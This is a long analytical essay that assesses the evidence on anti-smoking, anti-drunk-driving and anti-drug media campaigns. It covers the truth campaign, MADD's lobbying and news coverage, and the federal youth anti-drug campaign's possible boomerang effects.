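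Two years into Florida's campaign, teenagers there thought worse of tobacco companies than teenagers elsewhere in the country, and those who agreed that cigarette companies lie were less likely to smoke. In an Australian study, adults who watched *The Insider*, a film about deception in the tobacco industry, came away with a lower opinion of tobacco executives' honesty and the industry's conduct than adults who watched *Erin Brockovich*, which has a similar plot about a different industry. The *Insider* viewers also seemed less inclined to smoke, but that result stopped being significant when the researchers included people who had answered late.

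In the most useful comparison of smoking rates from outside the truth evaluations, youth smoking fell nearly twice as fast from 1999 to 2002 in states with their own industry-focused campaigns as in states without them. The comparison adjusted for cigarette prices and exposure to the national truth campaign.

In three of the randomised trials, researchers showed school students various kinds of anti-smoking advertisement and asked about their intentions to smoke. The industry-focused advertisements did not lower those intentions in any of the three, though advertisements about the unhappy lives of smokers did in one trial. The reviewers think a brief showing is too weak a test, and they point out that only 34% of participants in that trial correctly identified what the industry-focused advertisements were about. Both objections are fair, but they don't strengthen the non-randomised studies,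 where a teenager's existing dislike of smoking could explain the results.

The policy route depends most on support for action against the industry, but the evidence on that support is thinner. In a four-country survey, smokers who thought about the companies' conduct, or who wanted the companies to take more responsibility for the harm, were more likely to favour regulating them. Another analysis fitted a statistical model in which people learn of the industry's deception, come to mistrust it and then support measures against it. *Adolescent Support for Tobacco Control Policies and Associations with Tobacco Denormalization Beliefs*, a study of nearly 14,000 young people in Hong Kong, suggests that the link between such beliefs and support for tobacco policies may be stronger among non-smokers than smokers.

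These are correlations, and the causation could be reversed. Someone who already wants stricter rules has a reason to think badly of the companies, and a non-smoker gives up nothing by supporting the rules. The reviewers called the evidence on views of the industry and its regulation mixed, and wrote only that industry-focused messages could increase political will. It is reasonable to believe that the truth campaign made many teenagers distrust tobacco companies, but there is much less reason to think it made tobacco laws a priority for them, and most of its audience was too young to vote.

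### The message or the money

Even if the truth campaign reduced smoking, its attacks on tobacco companies may not have been the reason. The states with industry-focused campaigns had also decided to pay for anti-smoking advertising, so comparing them with other states doesn't separate the effect of the message from the effect of the spending.

Philip Morris spent heavily on "Think. Don't Smoke", which had a different message from the truth campaign and apparently achieved nothing, so money alone can't have been enough. This is only limited evidence that the message made the difference, because the campaigns also had different sponsors, and a cigarette company had an obvious reason to choose weak advertisements.

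Studies that compared types of advertisement disagreed. Farrelly and colleagues describe two in *Getting to the Truth*. Goldman and Glantz (1998) judged from 186 focus groups that advertisements about industry manipulation and second-hand smoke persuaded young people most. Pechmann and Reibling (2000) surveyed 7th and 10th graders and found that advertisements showing attractive young people refusing cigarettes, an approach close to that of Philip Morris, persuaded them most. A later review of anti-smoking advertising for teenagers concluded that no single approach works.

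A federal campaign, The Real Cost, gives a further reason to doubt that attacking the companies is necessary. The Food and Drug Administration launched it in 2014 and focused it on damage to teeth and skin and the loss of control that comes with addiction. *Cost-Effectiveness of Using Mass Media to Prevent Tobacco Use among Youth* cites an evaluation that found it cost-effective. So competent health advertisements with a large budget may work about as well as attacks on the industry. Attacking the industry probably helped the truth campaign get the attention of teenagers who would have ignored a lecture, but the studies don't show how much it added.

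### Budget cuts and the vilification clause

Florida began cutting its campaign within two years of the launch. *Changes in Youth Cigarette Use Following the Dismantling of an Antitobacco Media Campaign* (Dietz, Westphal and colleagues, 2010) reports that the programme's budget fell from $78 million to $38.7 million in the 1999–2000 legislative year, then to $7.1 million, and to $1 million in 2003. By then the state had its own evidence that the campaign was working. Hicks cites a health department survey in which the share of young people who had used tobacco in the past month had fallen 7.4 percentage points since 1998.

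The tobacco industry also contributed to such cuts elsewhere. Temple University's *Tobacco industry vs. anti-smoking ads* (2008) summarises Jennifer Ibrahim's research on four anti-smoking campaigns. Tobacco companies tried to stop campaigns from starting and to cut their funding, for instance by citing a fiscal crisis. They also tried to weaken the messages or limit who saw them, and argued that the campaigns duplicated other work.

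Dietz and colleagues surveyed about 1,800 Florida teenagers at a time, six times during the campaign and twice after it. Smoking fell by 31.3% between 1998 and 2001. It fell by another 14.6% by 2004, after the advertisements had stopped, and then rose by 6.8% by 2006. The overall rise was not statistically significant. The 21.2% rise among those aged 16 and over was significant only on a one-tailed test, which looks for change in a single direction. The more usual two-tailed test would give a p-value of about 0.11. Dietz and colleagues interpret the delay before the rise as the time it took for teenagers who had seen the campaign to grow up and leave the survey. The explanation is plausible, but two surveys after the campaign, with no comparison state, can't show that ending the campaign caused the increase.

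The national campaign reached three-quarters of American teenagers in its first year, but its funding was also insecure. The tobacco companies owed the foundation's main education fund annual payments only until 2003. After that, they had to pay only if their combined market share stayed above 99.05%, and it didn't. In 2005 the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an advocacy group, used the newly published Farrelly study to call for the "political will" to keep truth and the state programmes going.

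The settlement also barred the education fund from paying for any "personal attack on, or vilification of" a person or company. Lorillard, the maker of Newport cigarettes, argued that truth had broken this rule. It objected to several advertisements, including a radio spot in which a man claiming to be a dog walker phoned the company and offered to sell it dog urine, on the grounds that cigarettes contain urea. Lorillard threatened to sue, but the foundation went to court first, in Delaware in 2002, seeking a ruling that it had done nothing wrong. It won in 2005 and again in 2006, when the Delaware Supreme Court held in *Lorillard v. American Legacy Foundation* that the advertisements were neither vilification nor personal attacks.

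The ruling left the foundation free to criticise the companies in its chosen style, but it came after most of the settlement payments had ended. The foundation had to accept the clause to receive the industry's money. Activists who paint over billboards at their own expense risk prosecution, but they have signed no agreement limiting how harshly they can criticise companies.

### The relaunched campaign and the official reviews

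By 2013, 9% of Americans aged 12 to 17 smoked, down from 23% when the national campaign began, according to *Cost and Threshold Analysis of the FinishIt Campaign to Prevent Youth Smoking*. More people were starting to smoke as young adults, and teenagers had moved from television to social media. The foundation, now called Truth Initiative, relaunched truth in 2014 under the slogan "Finish It" and aimed it at people aged 15 to 21.

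Truth Initiative's *truth campaign linked with decreased smoking and increased support for anti-tobacco social movement* reports on a sample of nearly 9,000 people in that age group. Those with greater awareness of the advertisements developed stronger anti-smoking attitudes and more support for a social movement to end tobacco use, and over two years they progressed more slowly towards smoking. The organisation credits the campaign with preventing about 300,000 young people from becoming smokers in 2015 and 2016. Support for a social movement is closer to political support than anything in the early evaluations, though backing a movement in a survey takes much less effort than joining one. The study is also the funder's own, and it relies on people's awareness of the advertisements, so selective recall could account for some of the result.

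The Surgeon General's 2012 report on youth tobacco use found sufficient evidence to conclude that mass media campaigns can prevent young people from starting to smoke and reduce the number who do. That conclusion covers many kinds of campaigns and does not single out those that attack the tobacco industry. A 2008 National Cancer Institute report, quoted by the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, found that the tobacco companies' own prevention programmes were "generally ineffective" and may have led some young people to start smoking.

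CrimeSolutions reviewed the two Farrelly studies and rated truth "Promising", which means the programme may achieve its aims. It advises some caution about both results, because school programmes and local laws against selling tobacco to minors could have reduced teenage smoking in the same years.

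## Mothers Against Drunk Driving, news coverage and new laws

A bereaved mother founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD) in California in 1980. Unlike the truth campaign's commercials, which did not ask for legislation, MADD sought stricter laws from the start and relied heavily on news coverage to get them. Researchers have since tried to determine whether the coverage led to the laws, and whether either reduced drunk driving.

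### How the group began

In May 1980 a drunk driver with several previous convictions killed Candy Lightner's 13-year-old daughter, Cari, as she walked beside a road. Later that year Lightner spoke at a traffic safety conference about a girl who had died this way, and revealed only at the end that the girl was her daughter. Barron Lerner's *How Americans Learned to Condemn Drunk Driving* quotes her recollection of the "pandemonium" that followed, as reporters ran out to call their photographers.

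At the time, drivers who had killed someone often pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour or a traffic violation. According to Brown and Russell's *MADD and Traffic Safety*, the group's own account from the mid-1990s, courts mostly sent drunk drivers to education and treatment programmes. Lightner wanted the courts to treat them as criminals.

A journalist, Doris Aiken, had begun campaigning before her, founding Remove Intoxicated Drivers in 1978 after a very drunk driver killed two teenagers in New York state. Federal officials had started even earlier. A 1968 government report estimated that alcohol contributed to 25,000 road deaths a year, and in the early 1970s the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) organised police crackdowns in 35 communities. Night-time crashes fell in 12 of them. But newspapers paid little attention. Yanovitzky, who recounts this history, reports almost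 no national coverage of drunk driving in 1978 and an average of 30 stories a month in 1984. He cites the sociologist John McCarthy, who argues that officials welcomed the citizens' groups as the link they had lacked between their own work and the press.

By 1985 MADD had 360 chapters, more than 600,000 members and donors, a full-time professional staff and a budget of nearly $10 million. Its origins and membership were grassroots, but within five years it was also a well-funded national organisation. Federal money supported some of its training, highway safety officials helped design its programmes, and companies sponsored some of those programmes.

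Most members of the early groups were victims or their relatives, and they told their stories to legislators and reporters, as bereaved parents have since done over chatbots. Lightner worked with Cindi Lamb, whose baby daughter had been paralysed by a drunk driver. The sociologist Craig Reinarman thought these stories suited journalists extremely well. Reporters had treated each crash as a separate accident, and now they had a villain, a sympathetic parent and an official they could ask about plans to address the problem.

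To test whether the groups increased coverage, McCarthy compared 111 communities between 1979 and 1987. Local newspapers were much more likely to report on drunk driving where there was an activist group, even after he adjusted for the size of the community and its media market. Groups that concentrated on victims and services for them got more coverage than groups that concentrated on public awareness. It is uncertain whether the groups caused the extra coverage, since a notorious local crash could lead people to form a group and would have made the papers anyway. But the difference between the two kinds of group is harder to explain that way, and it fits what Reinarman says about journalists.

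### The laws it asked for

MADD's early goals were mandatory jail for repeat offenders, a higher drinking age, limits on the sale of cut-price drinks, and rights for victims in criminal cases. Lerner counts more than 700 new state drunk-driving laws by the mid-1980s. Brown and Russell report more than 1,250 by 1990, plus about 1,000 on victims' rights, and say that others credited MADD with promoting them. Totals like these are a poor measure of influence, because a small change in penalties counts the same as a major reform.

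Voas and Fell (2011), in *Preventing Impaired Driving Opportunities and Problems*, identify five basic laws that most states eventually passed. The first made it an offence to drive with a blood alcohol level of 0.10% or more, however sober the driver seemed, and a later one lowered the limit to 0.08%. Another allowed the state to suspend a driver's licence on arrest, without waiting for a conviction. The other two raised the drinking age to 21 and banned drivers under 21 from having any alcohol in their blood.

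The federal government pressured states to pass some of these laws. In July 1984 President Reagan signed a drinking-age law that threatened states with the loss of federal highway money, and Congress used the same threat for other drunk-driving laws. A campaign that persuaded Congress could therefore change the law in states where it had few supporters.

### The fall in deaths

Alcohol-related traffic deaths fell 34%, from 25,170 in 1982 to 16,580 in 1994, according to Hedlund's *Partners in progress*. Their share of all traffic deaths fell from 57% to 41%. These figures imply that deaths in crashes without alcohol rose from about 19,000 to about 24,000. Safer cars and better roads should have reduced both kinds of death, so they are unlikely to be the main explanation for the fall in alcohol-related deaths.

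MADD's supporters often count from 1980, when there were an estimated 28,000 deaths. But national records of drunk-driving deaths only began in 1982, according to MADD's *Updated Data Reveals Almost Five Percent Drop in Annual Drunk Driving Fatalities* (2011). The lack of reliable figures for the late 1970s makes it hard to check whether deaths were already falling before Lightner started. On the narrower measure in that press release, deaths fell from 21,113 in 1982 to 10,228 in 2010. They then stopped falling, and the Ad Council (2025), which produces public service advertising, reports that 30% of American traffic deaths still involve an alcohol-impaired driver.

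Voas and Fell describe an analysis of fatal crashes from 1982 to 2005 that attributed 44% of the reduction to the five laws. It attributed another part to an ageing population and a higher proportion of women drivers, since older people and women have fewer alcohol-related fatal crashes. A small drop in drinking, particularly of beer, accounted for a little more. Drunk-driving crashes also fell in other industrialised countries over a similar period, which an American pressure group can't have caused. Voas and Fell think better methods of measuring blood alcohol, including roadside breath tests, may have been part of the reason.

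The 44% is an estimate of the laws' effect, and some states would have passed some of them without MADD. Still, if the laws prevented that many deaths, a campaign could have saved many lives by getting them passed sooner.

### Yanovitzky's study of coverage and policy

Yanovitzky tested whether news coverage of drunk driving helped to produce government activity. He analysed almost 16,000 national news stories from 1978 to 1995 and compared the amount of coverage each year with seven measures of that activity. Three measured policy attention: bills introduced in Congress, special hearings on drunk driving, and routine hearings on matters such as budgets and nominations. The other four measured policy action: federal spending on enforcement, federal spending on prevention, and the share of drivers covered by each of two state laws, the 0.10% limit and immediate licence suspension, which he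 calls administrative licence revocation.

Members of Congress introduced five bills on drunk driving between 1978 and 1980, 25 in the next four years and 39 in the four years after that. The number of special hearings rose from one to 13 and then to 16. News coverage rose steeply in the same period and peaked in 1983 and 1984. About 60% of the bills aimed to deter drivers with tougher laws and penalties, which was also the most common remedy in the news.

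Since everything was rising at once, Yanovitzky needed a way to tell whether coverage came first. He used a regression that predicts each measure from its own value in the previous year and the previous year's coverage. For bills, the equation is:

bills this year = a + b × (bills last year) + c × (news stories last year) + error

The model includes last year's bills because other influences, such as lobbying by activists, could raise both bills and coverage, and last year's number of bills should already reflect much of their effect. If adding last year's coverage still improves the prediction, that is some evidence that coverage led to bills. It is not proof, because an influence that reached journalists a year before it reached Congress would produce the same result.

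Coverage improved the prediction for two of the seven measures. It explained a further 31% of the year-to-year variation in the number of bills and a further 12% for special hearings. An extra 100 stories in one year was associated with about 0.7 more bills in the next. Yanovitzky also ran the regressions in the other direction and found that policy activity did not significantly predict later coverage.

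News coverage predicted policy attention but not policy action. The same method showed no effect of coverage on routine hearings, either kind of federal spending, or the adoption of either state law.

These findings rest on 17 yearly observations, because the study covers 18 years and the first has no previous year to compare with. With so few, one or two unusual years can change the result. Given the margin of error, the estimate for bills could be anywhere from almost zero to about 1.3 bills per 100 stories. A small sample also makes it easy to miss real effects, so the findings of no effect on spending and state laws are weak. Yearly data are also badly suited to the question, as Yanovitzky acknowledges, because coverage usually affects what people think about within about four weeks.

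The pattern is still plausible, because a member of Congress can easily introduce a bill in response to the news, while a budget goes through many offices and changes slowly. Federal spending on enforcement grew fastest between 1978 and 1980, before the surge in coverage. Spending on prevention and public education rose from $33.4 million in 1984 to $83.4 million in 1995, when coverage was past its peak.

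Yanovitzky thought coverage and state laws might be linked non-linearly, so he tried a second model. In this model, each news story persuades a small fixed share of those who have not yet adopted a law, and its effect halves each day. He also included federal legislation and allowed for a three-month delay between coverage and adoption.

This model did link coverage to state laws. Federal legislation alone explained 18% of the variation in the spread of licence-revocation laws and 31% for the 0.10% limit. With coverage added, the figures were 98% and 99%. These figures are less impressive than they look because states rarely repealed such laws, so almost anything that accumulates over time will match their spread closely. For licence revocation, a straight line fitted nearly as well as the full model. On one standard measure of fit, where lower is better, the line scored −3.25 and the model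 −3.52.

The model fitted clearly better than a straight line for the 0.10% limit, which spread quickly between 1978 and 1984 and slowly afterwards. But a straight line fits that pattern poorly, and many other curves that rise and then flatten would probably have fitted just as well as the model. Yanovitzky also picked the three-month delay because it fitted best, which gave the model an advantage over the line.

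According to the National Academies' *Content Analysis of Alcohol-Impaired Driving Stories in the News* (2018), a later article by Yanovitzky covering the same years found that news coverage contributed significantly to policy actions. Judging by the dissertation, that claim depends on the second model. The simpler regressions support it only for bills and special hearings.

Coverage could also have changed state laws indirectly, by helping to pass a bill in Congress that threatened states' highway money. If states then responded over several years, the regressions would mostly miss the effect because they compare each year with the one before.

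### Whether coverage changed drivers' behaviour

In a 1999 study, Yanovitzky and Bennett examined whether news coverage reduced drunk driving directly or by leading to new laws. They found a relationship between coverage and behaviour, but the direct effect disappeared once they controlled for legislation. This would happen if coverage worked by leading to new laws, but also if the laws worked and coverage merely increased at the same time. There is only thin evidence that coverage led to the laws.

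A California study points the other way. Rogers and Schoenig, as reported by Brown and Russell, examined the effects of the state's 1982 drunk-driving law, which raised penalties and introduced the 0.10% limit. When they added the date of MADD's formation to their time series as a separate event, it was associated with a larger drop than the law was. They concluded that publicity and social factors from before the law had triggered most of the reduction. But the date also captures the effects of everything else that changed in California in 1980, a weakness it shares with the yes-or-no variables in the studies of anti-smoking messages.

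The two findings may conflict less than they seem to. Laws deter people who expect to be caught, and that expectation depends partly on the news. Voas and Fell cite a study in which strong news coverage doubled the effect of an intensive enforcement programme on alcohol-related crashes. They also mention a survey at police checkpoints in which drivers who had been stopped and questioned worried less about arrest than drivers who had only passed by. This may be because American police can't breath-test everyone they stop, and they miss about half of those over the limit.

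Social disapproval is a third possibility. Yanovitzky found that news coverage made a small independent contribution to disapproval of drunk driving, but could not tell whether people learned to disapprove from the news or from each other.

*Onset of a Declining Trend in Fatal Motor Vehicle Crashes Involving Drunk-driving* describes a similar sequence in Japan. Fatal crashes involving drunk drivers began to decline around the time of some high-profile crashes. Those crashes helped start a public debate that led to new policies. The study did not measure news coverage, so it can't separate the effect of the debate from that of the policies.

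### An experiment with news stories

It is easier to test whether a news story changes what its readers support. Slater, Hayes and colleagues (2012), in *Increasing Support for Alcohol-Control Enforcement Through News Coverage of Alcohol's Role*, chose 60 stories at random from local American newspapers, about violent crimes, car crashes and other injuries. They edited each one into two versions, one that named alcohol as a cause and one that did not mention it. Then they gave 789 adults one story each, and told them that the purpose was to evaluate the writing. (The published abstract gives the number as 785.)

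People who had read that alcohol was a cause were more supportive of enforcing alcohol laws, such as those against selling to minors or serving drunk customers. The effect was similar for stories about crimes and stories about injuries. Using 60 real stories makes the result more convincing than an experiment with one invented article, which might have worked because of a quirk in its wording.

But the stories did not increase support for new laws. Ohio State University's *News Articles Linking Alcohol To Crimes Or Accidents Increase Support For Liquor* (2012) lists the proposals the researchers asked about: limits on the number of bars and liquor stores, restrictions on advertising, and legal liability for people who serve drunk customers. Readers of the two versions supported these equally. Michael Slater, one of the researchers, blamed the political mood against government control of business.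 A simpler possibility is that a story about a drunk person who hurts someone makes readers want the rules applied to that person, but gives them no reason to think about bars or advertising.

Stories about drunk drivers can probably help a group like MADD raise support for arresting and punishing those drivers, but raising support for restrictions on alcohol sellers seems to require a different story, or more than one. As in other survey experiments, the effect may fade, and people who become more supportive of a policy don't necessarily consider the issue more important.

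An earlier study by Slater's group found that newspapers mentioned alcohol in 7.3% of stories about violent crime and 4.8% of stories about accidental injuries, though public health estimates suggest that it plays a part in more than 30% of deaths from these causes. Slater suggested that police forces should note alcohol involvement in their reports so that journalists would see it.

### Paid and donated advertising against drunk driving

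Advertising campaigns against drunk driving ran throughout these years, but Yanovitzky points out that their designers aimed to persuade drivers, not to change the law. The campaigns are a useful comparison because they test the effect of direct persuasion largely on its own.

Elder, Shults and colleagues (2004), in *Effectiveness of Mass Media Campaigns for Reducing Drinking and Driving*, reviewed eight studies and found a median 13% decrease in alcohol-related crashes. They included a campaign only if police enforcement and other measures had stayed roughly constant or the study had adjusted for changes in them. Campaigns that threatened drivers with arrest did about as well as campaigns about injury and guilt.

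The best comparison in the review is between two Kansas cities that broadcast the same advertisements. Wichita paid for the airtime, while Kansas City used donated airtime. The advertisements reached about half as many people in Kansas City, and their estimated effect there was about half as large. This suggests that exposure matters, although two cities can differ in many other ways.

Other studies in the review were weaker. One estimated that a campaign in Vermont had cut the proportion of drivers over the limit by a net 158%, a figure that combines a 37% fall in the campaign counties with a 121% rise in the comparison counties. The samples contained a few dozen drivers. In the Australian state of Victoria, a campaign with graphic crash scenes and the slogan "Drink and drive—You're a bloody idiot" coincided with more breath testing and a recession, and critics doubted that the evaluation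 had allowed for both. Elder and colleagues acknowledged that no single study was conclusive. They relied on the consistency of the results, and warned that studies with good results are more likely to be published.

A US public health task force recommends such campaigns on the basis of this review. Under the conditions in The Community Guide's *Motor Vehicle Injury Alcohol-Impaired Driving*, a campaign must be well planned, reach enough people and run alongside other measures against drunk driving.

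Later reviews were less favourable. *A systematic review* (Yadav and Kobayashi, 2015) covered 19 studies, including three from the earlier review. Crashes fell by a median of 15.1% in the studies that isolated the effect of advertising and 8.6% in those that mixed it with extra enforcement. But when Yadav and Kobayashi pooled the seven studies with comparable figures, the relative risk was 1.00 (95% confidence interval 0.94 to 1.06). Drivers in those seven places were no safer after the campaigns than before, and an average effect as large as 13% there is unlikely. Both results can be correct, because a median counts a small study as much as a large one and most of the 19 studies were not in the pooled estimate.

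One of their studies, from New Zealand, found that the advertising had no effect on fatal crashes among men aged 15 to 34, its target group. Crashes fell by about 30% among men aged 35 to 54.

Britain's College of Policing, which summarises research for police forces, concludes that the evidence overall suggests campaigns have no impact, though well-executed ones combined with enforcement may help. *Effects of interventions for preventing road traffic crashes*, an overview of reviews, cites a meta-analysis in which road safety campaigns of all kinds reduced crashes by 9%. The overview also rated three of the five reviews of public awareness campaigns as critically low in quality. At most, this research seems to support a modest effect in some places, mostly where drivers already had reason to fear the police.

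American campaigns have mostly depended on donated airtime, which is rarely the best. *More prime-time ads could kick drunken driving to the curb* (Kelley, 2017) describes a Cornell University study of every alcohol-related public service announcement on American television from 1996 to 2010. Stations in the average market showed a combined seven a month in prime time. The announcements as a whole had very small effects on fatal crashes, and those about alcohol abuse in general had no effect.

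Prime-time announcements looked more effective. Doubling their number in one month was associated with 0.0857 fewer fatal drunk-driving crashes per 100,000 people the next month. Kelley reports that this would prevent a little over 35 such crashes a year in a city of a million. That is hard to believe, because an average American city of that size has only about 31 drunk-driving deaths a year in total. The monthly figure comes to only about 10 crashes a year (0.0857 × 10 × 12), though the rest may come from effects that lasted several months. Cities that showed more announcements in prime time probably differed in other ways too.

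None of these reviews tested the effect of news coverage, which MADD was best at getting. Elder and colleagues deliberately excluded it, so weak results for advertising don't show that a campaign built on news stories was also weak.

### Drunk drivers and the alcohol industry

MADD mostly blamed drunk drivers for drunk driving, whereas the truth campaign blamed tobacco companies for smoking. Reinarman argued that MADD's focus on the "killer drunk" spared the alcohol industry from blame, so the industry could support the movement, and newspapers and broadcasters could condemn drunk driving without upsetting their advertisers. On this view, MADD succeeded in the press partly because it blamed drivers rather than the industry.

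MADD's demands don't quite fit the criticism. It wanted limits on discounted drinks from the beginning, and its goals for the 1990s included responsible marketing and making bars liable for damage done by customers they had served. Lerner writes that the beverage industry vehemently opposed both the higher drinking age and the lower alcohol limits. In 2000 John Doyle of the American Beverage Institute, a trade group, complained that the laws were turning responsible social drinkers into outcasts. Lightner, who left MADD in 1985, also came to think it had turned against alcohol itself.

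Reinarman's point holds up better for the coverage and the laws than for the organisation. Congress held hearings on alcohol advertising and warning labels, but most of the bills aimed to deter drivers. The National Academies' analysis of 147 news stories from 2010 to 2017 found that individual responsibility was the most common theme, present in half of them. About 45% were purely episodic, reporting only a single crash or arrest. Reporters quoted or cited law enforcement in 27% of the stories, safety advocates in 21%, victims' families in 16% and alcohol retailers in 2%. A single person coded all the stories. They also date from 30 years after MADD began, so they can't show that MADD caused the emphasis, and crime reporting might have looked like this anyway.

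Blaming the driver let legislators vote for harsher penalties without making many enemies, because few politicians wanted to defend drunk drivers. Laws that affect people who have two glasses of wine with dinner are much harder to pass. MADD now asks states to lower the blood alcohol limit from 0.08% to 0.05% and to require every convicted drunk driver to use an ignition interlock, a device that stops a car from starting if the driver has been drinking. Lerner notes that only Utah had adopted the 0.05% limit by 2019. Some of the countries that have come closest to eliminating drunk driving use 0.02%.

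We can't tell whether a campaign against brewers and distillers would have done better. It would have faced a united industry from the start and might have received much less sympathetic coverage. MADD's approach produced laws against drunk drivers, and researchers attribute a large part of the fall in deaths to those laws.

### Lobbying and learning between states

*Diffusion of Impaired Driving Laws Among U.S. States* (2015) followed the adoption of seven laws between 1980 and 2010. According to Claims Journal's *Driver Age and Neighboring States Best Predictor of Drunk Driving Law Adoption* (2015), the best predictors of a state's first drunk-driving laws were a large population of young people and a neighbouring state that already had similar laws. The overall rate of traffic deaths did not predict adoption, which suggests that legislators were not simply responding to the danger on their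 roads. The political makeup of the state government was not among the strongest predictors.

States might copy their neighbours' laws because those laws worked, or because an organisation with chapters in every state asked for the same law everywhere. Yu, Jennings and Butler (2020), in *Lobbying, Learning, and Policy Reinvention*, tried to separate these explanations using data from 1983 to 2000. They paired each state with every other state in each year and tested whether the first adopted a more comprehensive version of laws that had succeeded in the second, and whether this depended on how much MADD had lobbied.

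Success in other states was associated with more comprehensive laws where MADD lobbied relatively little, and MADD's lobbying was associated with more comprehensive laws where other states had relatively little success to show. Yu and colleagues treat lobbying as an alternative source of information about which policies work that could replace legislators' own learning.

Whether that is good or bad depends on what MADD was asking for. A legislature that follows a lobby and ignores results elsewhere could pass laws that don't work, and the lobbying seems to have mattered most where the evidence from other states was weakest. But some state has to try a law before others can learn from its results. The study also can't rule out that MADD put most of its effort into states whose legislators were already ignoring the evidence, in which case its lobbying would not have displaced any learning.

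## American anti-drug advertising and the risk of backfire

MADD could campaign for new laws, but marijuana and methamphetamine were already illegal, so American anti-drug advertisers have relied mainly on persuading teenagers not to try them. Their largest campaign cost more than $1 billion, with no sign that it reduced marijuana use nationally and some evidence that it made a few teenagers more likely to start.

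### The federal campaign, 1998–2004

The White House's drug policy office began the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign in 1998. Congress gave the campaign $1.225 billion up to 2004, according to *ONDCP Media Campaign* (2006), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes. Advertising agencies working with the Partnership for a Drug-Free America, a non-profit group, made most of the commercials for free, and the government bought the airtime. Community groups joined as partners, but officials and professionals ran the campaign.

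The office consulted more than 200 experts and expected drug use to fall within two or three years. Some commercials taught teenagers how to refuse drugs, others presented alternatives such as sport, and others warned of poor grades or disappointed parents. In 2002, after poor early results, the office shifted its attention to 14- to 16-year-olds and to the harms of marijuana.

Congress also required an evaluation, which the research company Westat and the University of Pennsylvania carried out at a cost of $42.7 million. *Effects of the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign on youths* (Hornik, Jacobsohn and colleagues, 2008) reported the main results. Interviewers visited a national sample of young people aged 9 to 18 at home in four rounds between 1999 and 2004. The first round included 8,117 young people and the last included 5,126. Respondents heard the sensitive questions on headphones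 and answered them on a touch screen.

The evaluators measured exposure by playing recent commercials and asking respondents whether they remembered them. To check for false memories, they included some commercials that had never aired. Only 11% of respondents claimed to have seen these, compared with 45% for the real ones. Recall also closely matched the gross rating points that the campaign had bought for each commercial, so it seems to have been a reasonably good measure of exposure.

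*The Best Laid Plans* (Hornik and Jacobsohn, 2009) reports that 94% of respondents saw or heard at least one anti-drug message a month, and that the typical respondent recalled two or three a week. But those who saw more were no less likely to start using marijuana, and users who saw more were no more likely to quit. Past-month use rose from 7.2% in 2000 to 8.9% in 2002, then fell to 7.9% in 2003. Parents who saw the advertisements aimed at them talked to their children about drugs more, but the evaluators did not find that this had any overall effect on the children.

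The drug policy office cited other national surveys showing a fall in marijuana use. GAO replied that the decline had started before the main phase of the campaign, and that those surveys did not measure exposure to the advertisements. The office also said the evaluation was poorly suited to measuring the campaign's impact and was out of date because the campaign had since changed. GAO judged the evaluation sound and advised Congress to consider limiting the campaign's funding. Congress cut the budget from $99 million in 2007 to $60 million in 2008.

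The evaluation had no earlier survey for comparison because the campaign was already on the air nationally when the interviews began. The evaluators could therefore have missed an effect of the first few advertisements. GAO thought such an early effect unlikely because overall drug use in another survey was flat between 1998 and 1999.

GAO described two local studies with more favourable results. In Lexington, Kentucky, and Knoxville, Tennessee, the anti-marijuana commercials of 2002 and 2003 seemed to reduce marijuana use among teenagers who like risk and intense experiences. In South Dakota, researchers randomly assigned 45 high schools and their feeder middle schools to different amounts of drug education or none. Students who had the fullest set of lessons and saw anti-drug advertisements every week were less likely to use marijuana, while neither the lessons nor the advertisements had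 much effect alone. The researchers assigned only the lessons at random, so the evidence for the combination is weaker than the design suggests.

### Signs of a boomerang effect

The evaluators also looked at whether exposure in one round predicted answers in the next. Among young people who were not using marijuana, 82.3% of those who had seen fewer than four advertisements a month said in the next round that they definitely intended to avoid it, compared with 78.4% of those who had seen 12 or more. People with more exposure also later reported weaker disapproval of marijuana from friends and parents. Between the third and fourth rounds, they were slightly more likely to start using it.

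A simple explanation is that teenagers who were already curious about marijuana paid more attention to advertisements about it. The evaluators tried to rule this out. They used family background, media habits, schooling and other characteristics to estimate each person's likelihood of a given level of exposure, then compared people with similar scores who had seen different amounts. They also adjusted for each person's answers in the previous round. These adjustments make the explanation less likely, but they can't account for a difference the survey didn't measure, such as a new friend who smokes marijuana.

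The evaluators also ran so many tests, across several beliefs, two measures of exposure, different periods and nine subgroups, that some would come out significant by chance. The increase in starting marijuana appeared in the full sample in only one period, and over the whole campaign only in certain subgroups, including girls and 12½- to 13-year-olds. But chance should produce favourable results about as often as unfavourable ones, and the delayed effects on young people's beliefs were mostly unfavourable. A reanalysis by Scheier and Grenard also found possible harm among younger respondents but not older ones. The evidence that the campaign failed to reduce marijuana use is fairly strong, but Hornik and Jacobsohn themselves call the evidence of harm tentative.

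### Why an anti-drug advertisement might backfire

The evaluators proposed that anti-drug ads could backfire because frequent warnings make drug use seem common. A teenager who sees several anti-marijuana commercials a week may conclude that many peers use marijuana, and become more willing to try it.

Non-users who recalled more of the campaign's commercials were more likely to think that their peers used marijuana regularly, both in the same interview and a year or so later, even though some of the advertisements were supposed to convey that most young people don't use drugs. It is less certain that the commercials caused this belief, or that the belief led teenagers to try marijuana. The final evaluation report, quoted in Drug Policy Facts' *Evaluation Shows Poor Results for ONDCP Youth Antidrug Media Campaign*, only called it "possible" that perceived peer use linked the commercials to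 marijuana use. A teenager whose friends had started smoking marijuana might notice the commercials more, correctly think that use was common, and then try it, even if the commercials had no effect.

Distrust is another possible mechanism. *Your Tax Dollars at Work*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, discusses an experiment whose researchers tried to explain why anti-marijuana advertisements might make viewers more favourable to the drug. They suggested that people argue back when a message seems weak, contradicts what they already know or comes from a source they distrust. They also noted that critics had accused earlier American campaigns of exaggeration. But it was unclear what the experiment's attitude measure meant in practice, since it can pick up associations that a person knows about but doesn't agree with.

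Testing advertisements in advance may not prevent either problem. In *Avoiding the Boomerang*, 3,608 students in grades 5 to 12 watched anti-drug announcements, from a total of 30, and rated how effective they were. Such ratings can screen out commercials that teenagers find ridiculous. However, young people rated the federal campaign's commercials favourably, and more so over time. The stricter pre-testing that the drug policy office introduced in 2002 didn't improve the results.

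### The Montana Meth Project

The software entrepreneur Thomas Siebel founded the Montana Meth Project, which began in 2005 with the slogan "Not Even Once". The state later helped fund it. Its commercials were much more graphic than the federal ones. The National Communication Association describes one in which a girl steps into the shower and finds her future self, a bleeding addict, in the tub. In another, a teenage addict steals from his mother's purse and kicks her when she tries to stop him. *Unselling Meth*, in Stanford Social Innovation Review, reports that officials asked for some of the commercials to air only after 7 p.m.

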